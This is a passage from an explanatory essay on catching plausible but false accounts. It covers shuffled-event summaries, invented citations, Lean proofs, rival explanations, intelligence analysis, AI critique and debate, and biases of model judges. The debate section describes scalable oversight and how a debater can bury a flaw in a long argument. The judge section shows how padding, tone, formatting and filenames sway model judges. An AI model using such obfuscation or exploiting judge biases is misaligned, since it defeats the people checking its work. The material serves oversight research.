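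In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested the effect of getting only the order of events wrong. They had GPT-4o-mini break summaries of books and television episodes into events, then shuffled the events. The model wrote a new account from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time as though it had happened next. In one original summary, a man is violent before a break-up, and the woman later goes out with somebody else. In the altered version, the outing comes first and seems to have provoked the violence. People who inspected a sample of the altered accounts judged that 94% to 98% read smoothly, depending on how much the researchers had shuffled the events.

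The researchers measured how often each program would score a true summary above an altered one, so 50% is no better than guessing. FActScore scored 50.5%, and three programs that check whole sentences scored 52% to 57%. GPT-4o-mini, which also powered FActScore in this test, scored 64% when it judged the whole text at once. Today's models would probably do better as judges of whole texts. But a stronger model wouldn't fix the original FActScore procedure, because splitting the account into separate events removes the false order the program would need to detect.

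Claim-by-claim checking can detect such errors, but these programs missed them because the order of events wasn't on their lists of claims. Zheng and colleagues built a version that checks the order as well as the events themselves, and it beat the other claim-by-claim programs by more than 8%.

### Listing links and missing facts

A reviewer can check causal claims the same way. Words such as "so", "because", "led to" and "restored" mark causal links, but two sentences placed side by side can also imply one. For each link, the reviewer writes down what else would have to be true. If the release caused the failure, the errors must have begun after it, and servers that never received the new configuration should have been fine.

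Missing facts are harder to check because there is no sentence to copy out. It helps to list, before reading the draft, what any report of this kind should contain. For an outage, that might include the first sign of trouble, everything that started or changed around then, and which machines were unaffected. If the draft omits one of these, the reviewer can write the omission as a claim, such as "Nothing else started shortly before the errors", and check it.

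| Implied claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The errors began after the release at 02:10. | Monitoring log | Contradicted (02:02) |
| Servers without the new configuration had no errors. | Logs for each server | Not enough information |
| Halving the limit causes time-outs at normal traffic. | Trial on a test server | Not yet checked |
| No other job started in the half hour before the errors. | Job schedule | Contradicted (backup, 02:00) |
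| Only the revert could explain the recovery at 02:40. | Job schedule | Contradicted (backup finished) |

These checks work on the rewritten report as well as the original. They rule out the release as the start of the failure, but they don't prove that the backup was responsible, which would need its own list. A list also can't include a kind of fact that the reviewer hasn't thought of, though trying to write a rival account may bring more kinds to mind.

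### Three checks for a citation

A reference to another document needs three separate checks: whether the source exists, whether it says what the text attributes to it, and whether that supports the conclusion. Suppose the draft cites change record 4417 as evidence that the release caused the outage. The record exists and does say that the release halved the connection limit. But the team wrote the record before the outage, so it can't show what caused the outage.

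Reviewers often skip even the easiest of these checks. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations that GPTZero, which makes AI-detection tools, found in papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research. The citations came from 53 of the 4,841 papers scanned, about 1%, and three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

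The numbers are smaller in computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the count rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One reference had a real title and the correct venue, but every author was wrong. The people listed were all well-known researchers in the field, so the list would have looked natural to a specialist. Searching for the title alone would have found a real paper, so the first check has to cover the authors, venue and year too.

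These counts don't show that the invented references fooled anyone who looked them up. Conference reviewers mainly judge the research and may never have opened the reference list. The searches were also designed to find references to works that don't exist, so they don't measure how often a real source fails to support the text that cites it.

According to Scientific American, *The Future of Truth*, a book on AI and public debate, contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had invented or misattributed, as its author admitted. A reviewer would catch these by searching the original source for the exact words, but a paraphrase is harder to trace. Some of the researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed searched a paper for the chatbot's wording and found nothing, because the chatbot had rephrased the point.

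Several participants also opened sources whose titles or descriptions looked relevant and found that the sources didn't support the claims. One said that the title was "quite relevant" and that they found the problem only by checking the paper. A relevant title can make a citation seem to support a claim when it doesn't, just as a consistent story can make a false time seem correct.

### Proofs that a computer checks

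Mathematicians have the strictest form of claim-by-claim checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that software checks a formal proof down to the basic rules of logic. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in a language such as Lean, which accepts the proof only if each step follows. An elegant explanation doesn't help a proof pass, and a step that every specialist considers obvious will fail if its details are wrong.

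Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest such project so far. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages. In 24 days, the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean.

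The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. But 34 departures from the published record were more significant, and Axiom had to resolve them. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved the theorem in a different way. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The error may have lasted partly because later results that relied on the theorem would not have gone wrong and led anyone to recheck the proof.

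Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what the author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right, but it is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. Someone would soon notice this mistake because the statement can't be proved. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous because Lean will accept a valid proof of it.

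A reader can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 with code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. The checks for citations apply here too, since a valid proof may not support the claim beside it.

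Checking a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. The definitions behind Axiom's final theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false.

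Software can narrow down what people need to check. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) mentions a project on Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, whose main theorem depends on 227 linked items. A tool picked out 14 of them for people to review. The system in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) reports separately on whether the Lean statement matches the paper and whether its proof is complete. The first result comes from a language model, so it is less certain than Lean's own check.

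Even when a formal statement is correct and its proof is valid, the written argument may remain unchecked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and finds that the two arguments don't correspond. Lean's acceptance establishes the theorem it was given, but a reviewer still has to read the written proof to know whether it is sound.

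Logic can also help check incident reports, within limits. Kekatos and colleagues mention programs that turn these reports into logical constraints and test whether all the constraints can hold at once. The original draft would pass, because a release at 02:10 can cause errors at 02:12. If the reviewer adds the log's first error, at 02:02, and the rule that causes come before their effects, the program will find a contradiction.

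## Putting the case against the account

A reviewer can check only the claims they think of, and nothing in the incident report would make them think of a cause other than the release. Writing a different account of the same night can help, because the reviewer can then ask what the records should show if that account is right.

A rival account can also correct the reviewer's confidence. According to the story model, people are more confident in a story when it is the only coherent one they have. If the reviewer considers only the release as a cause, every fact that fits it seems to support it, including facts that fit another cause equally well.

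A rival explanation needs to be about as good as the original. "Something else may have gone wrong" explains nothing, so it will hardly weaken a draft that accounts for both the time-outs and the recovery. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, pass on similar advice for correcting false reports, saying that the new explanation should explain as much as the old one and be equally complex.

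### Finding the observation that separates two accounts

Suppose the service relies on an outside company to process payments, and that company's status page lists an outage from 02:02 to 02:40. The reviewer can now write a rival report:

> A payment supplier's system failed at 02:02. Requests that depended on it waited and then timed out. The supplier restored its system at 02:40, and service recovered.

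This account reads as well as the draft and explains the same events. Next, we ask what each account leads us to expect.

| Observation | If the release was the cause | If the supplier was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Requests timed out | Expected | Expected |
| Service recovered at 02:40 | Expected | Expected |
| Errors began at 02:02 | Very unlikely | Expected |

The recovery, which looked like the draft's best evidence, can't help the reviewer choose between the two accounts, because both predict it. Say the reviewer starts out thinking the release is four times as likely as the supplier to be at fault. If the recovery has a probability of 0.9 under either account, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Errors at 02:02 might have a probability of 0.9 if the supplier was at fault and only 0.02 if the release was, since the log's clock could be wrong. That ratio of 45 towards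 the supplier changes the odds to 4 to 45, and the probability that the release was to blame falls from 0.8 to 0.08.

These odds assume that one of the two accounts is true. But the nightly backup, which ran until 02:40, would also explain the early errors. To tell whether the backup or the supplier caused them, the reviewer needs different evidence, such as whether requests that never contacted the supplier failed too. If they did, the rival account is probably wrong as well, but writing it was still useful because it led the reviewer to the log entry for 02:02.

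### Considering the opposite

In 1984 the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a quick way of doing this in one's head, which is to consider the opposite. In one experiment people assessed new evidence on social issues, and in another they tested their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair as possible. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes one of the prompts, which asked people to imagine how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way.

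The reviewer of the incident report could try this on the customer's complaint at 02:05 by asking whether they would have doubted the customer's clock if the complaint had come at 02:15. If not, the reviewer is doubting the clock only because the complaint doesn't fit the account.

Reducing bias doesn't necessarily improve judgement, though. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* offers two unflattering explanations of why the technique works. People may average the two possibilities, or they may become unsure and choose answers nearer the middle of the scale. Either would make a reviewer doubt true and false accounts alike.

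Evidence from a task with a right answer is more encouraging. In the psychologist Peter Wason's rule-discovery task, people try to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets and hearing whether they fit. Many propose only sets that match their first guess. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, people trained to use opposites solved the task significantly more often. But they got feedback on every set they proposed, which reviewers don't get when they read a draft.

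### Auditors who argue against themselves

Auditors often have to decide whether to accept a client's innocent explanation for an odd figure. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Messier, Simon and Smith found in a 2013 paper that even experienced auditors fail to gather more evidence when the client's explanation seems plausible.

In *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, Koonce (1990) gave auditors an innocent explanation for an unusual change in a company's gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after paying for the goods sold. Auditors who wrote why the explanation might be right came to believe it more, and those who wrote why it might be wrong came to believe it less. When auditors did both, the case they wrote last seemed to influence them more. They also found it harder to start with the case against the explanation, so a reviewer should probably write the case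 for the draft first.

Auditors may believe an explanation less without finding anything wrong with it. Chung (1997), in *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment*, describes experiments by Heiman in which auditors estimated how likely it was that a particular accounting error had distorted a company's figures. They lowered their estimates after considering other explanations, and the estimates depended on the number of alternatives but not on their strength. This fits poorly with the advice to find a rival explanation of similar quality, and it suggests that several weak objections could lower a reviewer's confidence more than one good one.

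Chung's own experiment shows that the technique can do harm. The 271 participants, most of them fairly inexperienced auditors, worked alone or in groups to judge whether a company had stated its inventory fairly. Its managers had misstated it. Participants then wrote arguments either for or against their own judgement, and judged again. Arguing against their judgement, rather than for it, made participants who had been wrong more accurate and those who had been right less accurate. Some had evidently talked themselves out of a justified suspicion. Chung advises supervisors to use the technique sparingly, since they don't know in advance which auditors are right.

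Whether arguing against their own verdicts helps reviewers depends on how often they are wrong to begin with. For example, if it changed the minds of 30% of mistaken reviewers and 10% of correct ones, and 40 reviewers in 100 were mistaken, 12 would correct their verdicts and 6 would abandon correct ones. If only 10 were mistaken, 3 would correct their verdicts and 9 would abandon correct ones. Chung's participants received no new evidence between their two judgements, but some reviewers can open the log. They should treat the case against the draft as a reason to look there, and change the verdict only if the log supports the change.

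Keeping notes on both sides may be a gentler version of the same technique. *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions* (Austin, Hammersley and Ricci, 2019) compared auditors who documented evidence for and against their preliminary conclusion with auditors who documented only the evidence for it. Those who documented both sides were less dismissive of evidence that contradicted the managers' estimate, and then evaluated the estimate better. But the estimate was biased, so any extra doubt would have looked like an improvement.

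### A method from intelligence work

Intelligence services teach a more formal procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every hypothesis across the top of a table and every item of evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst sets aside items that don't distinguish between the hypotheses, then chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence for them. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on its assumptions and lists future events that would confirm or refute it.

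Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom, chosen at random, had received half a day's training in it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 clues, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each clue was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population. Bayes's theorem gives the Conda tribe the highest probability, 46%. Of the analysts trained in ACH, 36% chose it, compared with 33% of the others and the 25% expected from guessing.

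The training did change how analysts worked. Twenty of the 25 who had it considered how well each clue separated the tribes, compared with 8 of the 25 who didn't. But ACH doesn't account for how probable each hypothesis was at the start, and only 3 of the trained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. Only 5 of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe, and 9 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the same analysts' probability estimates and found that those from analysts who used ACH were less consistent and marginally less accurate.

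Results from other tests have been hardly more favourable. A 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues, with only 24 people, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in novices but not in people with experience of analysis, who had shown less of it anyway. A test of the version the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff found no significant effect on confirmation bias.

Dhami and colleagues see no reason to expect ACH to help with messy real problems when it doesn't help with a tidy one. That is a fair point about weighing evidence. But their task named all four tribes, and every untrained analyst listed them, so it couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of a rival hypothesis that nobody has mentioned. A reviewer with one polished draft would use ACH mainly for that purpose.

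### Asking a model to list the flaws

Reviewers can get the case against a draft from another source. Siebert and Siebert gave 251 people false information, retracted it, and tried several ways of undoing its influence. Giving people counter-arguments had a very large effect, and having them write their own had a medium one. The experiment measured opinions, not whether people could find errors, but it is a reason to try giving reviewers counter-arguments instead of asking them to write their own.

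In critique, a language model reads a text and lists its possible flaws, and a human reviewer decides which are real. For the incident report, the model might write that the draft gives no source for the time 02:12, that it doesn't mention other jobs running that night, and that nobody could have reverted the change within half an hour. The reviewer can check the first two objections against the monitoring log and the job schedule, and dismiss the third after looking at the release record.

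*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people looked for flaws in summaries. Those who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than they found unassisted. This figure counts only the real flaws people found, not the false ones they accepted. If an unaided reviewer finds four flaws in a summary, the critiques would raise that to six. That would still be a large gain if the reviewer also accepted one false flaw, but if they accepted eight, most of the corrections they asked the writer to make would be unnecessary.

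A judge can also reach the correct verdict by citing a flaw that isn't real. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of this kind check only whether the judge rightly accepts or rejects an answer. A judge who rejects the incident report because the revert seemed impossibly quick is right for the wrong reason, and will probably pass the next false draft if it has no detail that wrongly looks like an error. *FindTheFlaws* contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban in which experts have marked the actual errors, so researchers can test whether judges find them.

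### Giving the draft an opponent

Debate adds a defender who can answer the objections. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, a way for people to judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Two copies of a model take turns arguing for opposite answers and attacking each other's claims, and a judge picks the winner. If developers use debate for training, the winner receives the reward.

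Truth may have an advantage in a debate because refuting a false claim is often easier than defending one. The defender of a false account has to protect every part of it, so the opponent needs to find only one weak point, and the judge has to examine only the point in dispute. In a debate over the incident report, the release's defender might say that errors began at 02:12. The opponent cites the log entry for 02:02. The defender replies that the log's clock was ten minutes slow, and the opponent cites the complaint that the support system recorded at 02:05. The judge, who may know little about servers, then has to decide only whether two separate clocks were both wrong.

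*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the mixed results of early experiments with debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long passages. A year later, Michael and colleagues had debaters argue over a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better than with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, again with a text hidden from the judge, and found that making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as both debaters and judges on a wider range of tasks, and found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when no text was hidden.

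Two newer trials tested people who started with false beliefs. In both, the comparison group heard from one AI adviser, or consultant, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

| Trial | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
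| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream science on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. The AI systems could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them. Among people with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points, while an AI adviser lowered it by about as much. Sceptics improved with both, by 7 points after debate and 5 after hearing the adviser, and their final scores did not differ significantly between the two.

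Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few would know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had to keep to one coherent line of argument, so the false side had to tell a consistent story. The improvement after debate is therefore especially relevant to story-consistent errors. It is less impressive than it looks, though, because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it. The group with one adviser had started ten points higher. Combining the weighted votes of several judges for each debate produced a better result, 65.3%.

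### Fluent rivals and buried flaws

The opposing argument can be as fluent as the draft and just as wrong. In both trials, one of the two answers was always true, so a judge who rejected the false one was left with the true one. With an incident report, both answers may be false. If the backup caused the failure, but one side blames the release and the other blames the supplier, the judge must be free to reject both.

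Recchia and colleagues also worry that debaters may prefer whichever answer is easier to defend. A model might correctly identify the word most likely to come next in a document without being able to explain why, and then do better in a debate by arguing for a less likely word with a simple justification.

Still, a fluent opponent seems to do less damage than a fluent adviser whom nobody contradicts. In Rahman and colleagues' trial, judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

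A flaw can also be hard to find in a long argument. The debater defending a false answer may build a case from dozens of steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater may be able to tell which. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the judge hears the same complaint in debates where there isn't one. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and they disagree about how much it matters in practice. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to reduce the problem. One model breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how probable each claim is instead of having to locate the flaw. So far the support for this is mainly theoretical. Carro and colleagues' debaters had three turns of at most 100 words each, which left little room to hide a flaw, so we can't tell from their results how people would cope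 with longer arguments.

For the incident report, the log settles the dispute because it shows that the errors began before the release. Someone who blames the release can add any number of steps about queues and retries without changing that. The danger is greater when no single record can settle the dispute.

### Beating an adviser who is usually right

The single adviser in these trials argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Researchers have good reason to design trials this way, since it gives them equal numbers of cases where the adviser is right and where it is wrong, but it makes the adviser a poor one to follow. The models that reviewers use are often right far more than half the time, and it is much harder to do better than simply accepting a good model's answers. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned a model before answering scored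 lower than the model did alone.

Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much the choice matters. When their adviser argued for the truth, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions. When it argued for a falsehood, they ended up right in 37%. If people kept responding in the same way to an adviser with a better record, their accuracy would rise with the adviser's:

| How often the adviser is right | Always accepting its answer | Judging after hearing it | Judging after a debate |
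|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Debate does better only when the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. This estimate is crude because people would probably trust a better adviser more, which would move the third column towards the second. The debate judges also might have done better if they had known which side the model itself would have chosen.

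Other research supports the same conclusion. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Kenton and colleagues tried a fairer comparison, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Recchia and colleagues report that both groups found this adviser hard to beat reliably.

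However, reviewers should be judged on the errors they catch as well as on their overall accuracy, because a reviewer who accepts everything catches none. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and judges reach the correct verdict after 70% of debates, whether or not the model's answer is right. They will catch 7 of its 10 errors and wrongly reject 27 of its 90 correct answers. If each rejection is final, debate is worthwhile only when a missed error does at least about four times as much harm as a lost correct answer. If a rejection only leads somebody to open the log, each of the 27 false alarms may take just a few minutes to resolve.

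## Using a language model as the reviewer

A reviewer could ask a language model whether the incident report is correct. A model can read a whole night's monitoring log in seconds. But it learned from text people wrote, so it might accept false statements for some of the same reasons people do.

### Models and the conjunction rule

Recent chat models break the conjunction rule much less often than people do. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) reused an experiment from shortly before the 2020 presidential election, in which Americans estimated each candidate's chances of winning certain states and pairs of states. They ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 participants, giving it that person's age, gender, education and home state. People rated a combination as more probable than one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5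 did so in 18.8%. People also often rated a combination above both of its parts, which GPT-5 almost never did.

These questions contain hardly any story, though. Winning Ohio doesn't explain winning Missouri the way a halved connection limit explains a time-out, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations that make a claim seem more probable. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests what models infer from statements containing "probably", reports results that contradict the broader conclusion that GPT-5 reasons consistently about probability.

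*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of cases. But as the evidence in one direction grew stronger, the same models' estimates moved the wrong way 27% to 47% of the time.

A single sentence could also change an estimate a lot. When the researchers added a favourable detail to a scenario, such as that a startup's founder had ten years of industry experience, two models' estimates rose by 13 to 15 percentage points. An unfavourable detail lowered them by 7 to 10 points. Experience is real evidence, so the estimates should have moved, but the scenarios have no correct answers to show whether the estimates moved too far.

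A model can also do well on a famous problem and badly on a new one like it. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses between given answers and returns a probability for each without writing any text. Jev answered a well-known conjunction problem correctly in all 500 runs, but got an edited version with the same logic wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 new scenarios, it was wrong 54% of the time. It got nine of them wrong in every run and eleven right in every run, so a tester who tried only a few of the eleven would have thought it had mastered the rule.

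Jev is built for speed, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of chat models that reason before they answer. But chat models can also confuse a new problem with a familiar one. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changes the Linda problem so that the description says she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The description makes the second certain. The paper gives the solution from OpenAI's o1 as an example of the original puzzle corrupting the answer to the new one. A model reviewing an outage that looks like a typical bad release might make a similar mistake.

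### Semantic illusions and confabulations

Early models were easy to fool with questions like the one about Moses. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a version of GPT-3 fell for such questions 72% of the time. Later chat models did much better, but the Moses question is so well known that a right answer to it is little evidence that a model would catch a less familiar error.

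A test with less familiar questions could show whether a model is more likely to miss a false detail when it fits better. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) uses a suitable design from Hannon and Daneman's experiment with people. One version of a question refers to Snoopy, the cartoon dog, as a cat, which is close to the truth, and another refers to him as a mouse, which is further off. If a current model missed the error more often with "cat" than with "mouse", it would share at least part of the human weakness.

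Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "semantic illusion" in a slightly different sense, for a type of error in a model's own answers. When a model gives a confident wrong answer, they ask the question again with different wording, instructions and text-generation settings. If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model evidently had access to the fact. If every attempt produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. Replies that admit uncertainty form a separate category. The labels become fairly stable after about ten rewordings.

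Kim and colleagues applied these categories to 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using two models. The corrections worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The detection methods flagged confident errors less often than replies that admitted uncertainty, which readers already had reason to doubt.

Rephrasing a question may help a language model catch an error if the model has the information needed to check it. For example, a model that has the monitoring log but still accepts 02:12 may find the right time when the reviewer words the question differently. Without the log, it has no source for the time, however the reviewer asks.

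Even when rewording can help, one extra attempt often won't be enough. For a typical semantic illusion, only 17% of rewordings got the right answer from one model and 13% from the other, so taking the most common answer would often preserve the error. It would be safer to treat any disagreement between answers as a reason to open the log.

### Errors planted in research papers

A reviewer of a long document has to find the doubtful statement before asking about it. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list each paper's main claims, then rewrite passages to introduce errors that undermined those claims. Researchers who checked a sample of 58 errors judged 57 to be valid.

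Five models then read the altered papers and returned up to ten suspicious excerpts each, in order of importance. GPT-5 did best. The planted error was in its first excerpt for 9.0% of papers, in its first three for 19.2%, and in its full list for 39.1%. The other models' full lists included the error for between 19.8% and 35.2% of papers.

These figures probably understate how many ordinary errors the models would find. Xi and colleagues discarded an error if the model that wrote it considered it too easy or found it when searching the altered paper. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors passed this filter. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

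However, the lists contained many excerpts that didn't lead to the planted error. GPT-5 returned about 8.5 excerpts per paper, so a human reviewer would have to check about 850 passages from 100 papers to find 39 planted errors. Some of the other passages may contain mistakes by the papers' authors, but the benchmark doesn't count them.

The errors in FLAWS are story-consistent by design. Xi and colleagues told the models to keep each error logically coherent with the surrounding text and allowed them to change several passages, so an error in a method could come with a matching change in the discussion. But without a comparable set of errors that contradict the surrounding text, we can't tell from the results how much this consistency helped the errors go undetected.

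In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions in 257 conference papers. They had a model map each paper's claims, evidence and methods, then altered statements at different distances from the main claim to contradict the original, producing 1,164 contradictions. Their own reviewing system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims when it wrote four reviews of each paper, about four times as many as the next best system.

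All the systems tended to miss a contradiction more often the further it was from the main claim. People also miss more errors in the less prominent parts of a sentence. A false detail in an appendix may matter less, but a reviewer who relies on a model should expect it to miss more errors there.

The same system did much worse on errors that had led authors to withdraw real papers. It raised a similar problem in 26% of cases and identified the exact one in 16%. These papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, and some authors had explained their withdrawal only vaguely. The planted contradictions may also have been easier to spot, since people who read a sample of 50 judged that 34% did not flow coherently from the neighbouring sentences.

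The model-based systems did best on errors that clashed with the paper's story and worse on errors that fitted it or occurred naturally. We would expect this if models, like human reviewers, tend to miss errors that fit the story, but the tests used different models, papers and instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence. Researchers who build such benchmarks seldom record how well each error fits the paper's story. Doing so would let them compare detection rates for fitting and clashing errors of similar difficulty.

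### What sways a model judge

Many automated reviewers compare two answers and choose the better one. To find out what influences them, researchers keep the content the same and change something that shouldn't matter. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran twelve such tests on seven chat models (including five from 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol) and eight decision models like Jev. They also sent every original pair twice to subtract the verdict changes that happen by chance.

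The best-known bias, in which the order of the answers affects the verdict, has almost disappeared from chat models. For the 2026 models, swapping the order changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond those expected by chance, compared with 21 and 37 for two older models. The 2026 models also showed no bias towards answers said to come from a famous model or to have majority support.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five 2026 chat models were biased against good answers that the researchers had padded. Emotional language affected the verdicts as much as before. On mathematics and science questions, the 2026 models chose the better answer 94% to 98% of the time, but only 77% to 84% after the researchers changed the length or tone.

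Some of these changes of verdict may be reasonable. Both answers to each of these questions were correct, and the better one was just clearer, so an emotional rewrite could have made it worse. The judges also stopped favoring good answers when an invented citation was added. That would be a bias if they penalized citations in general, but some of the invented ones were implausible, and a careful reviewer should distrust those.

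The judges did respond to content. In one test, when the researchers broke the reasoning in the better answer but left its conclusion unchanged, the probability that a typical decision model gave to that answer fell by 0.83. However, the judge could compare the broken answer with a sound one, which a reviewer of a single report can't do.

Formatting also affects model judges' choices. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with text in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of five model judges chose markdown in 73% to 97% of pairs, whereas people chose it in 57%. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people, who judged 30 pairs.

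*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that models' assessments of the same text shifted slightly when its filename changed. The study also found a bias specific to individual documents that was at least as large as the one consistent across documents. Averaging over many documents could hide the document-specific bias, though it might still decide the verdict on a single document.

Testing whether models favour their own outputs is harder, because changing the author also changes the text. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test for this preference, but they cite a 2024 study that found it. *Judging the Judges* warns that a judge that seems to prefer one model's answers may just be responding to their quality. Since a famous name didn't bias the 2026 chat models, any preference they have for their own work probably comes from the writing itself, so removing the author's name would not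 prevent it.

### Judging research proposals

A model judge has even less evidence to use when no record can settle the question. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

With only 92 pairs, guessing would match at least 55 of the labels (about 60%) roughly one time in 25. A score of 60% is even weaker evidence of skill when it is the best of several models' scores. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score somewhat below 50% could be bad luck, but these results don't suggest that newer models judge proposals better.

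The result is a reason not to assume that a model skilled at mathematics or programming can also judge whether a research plan is sound. It doesn't mean that models are bad at finding false statements, because a proposal can be poor even if every sentence in it is true.

### Giving the model something to check against

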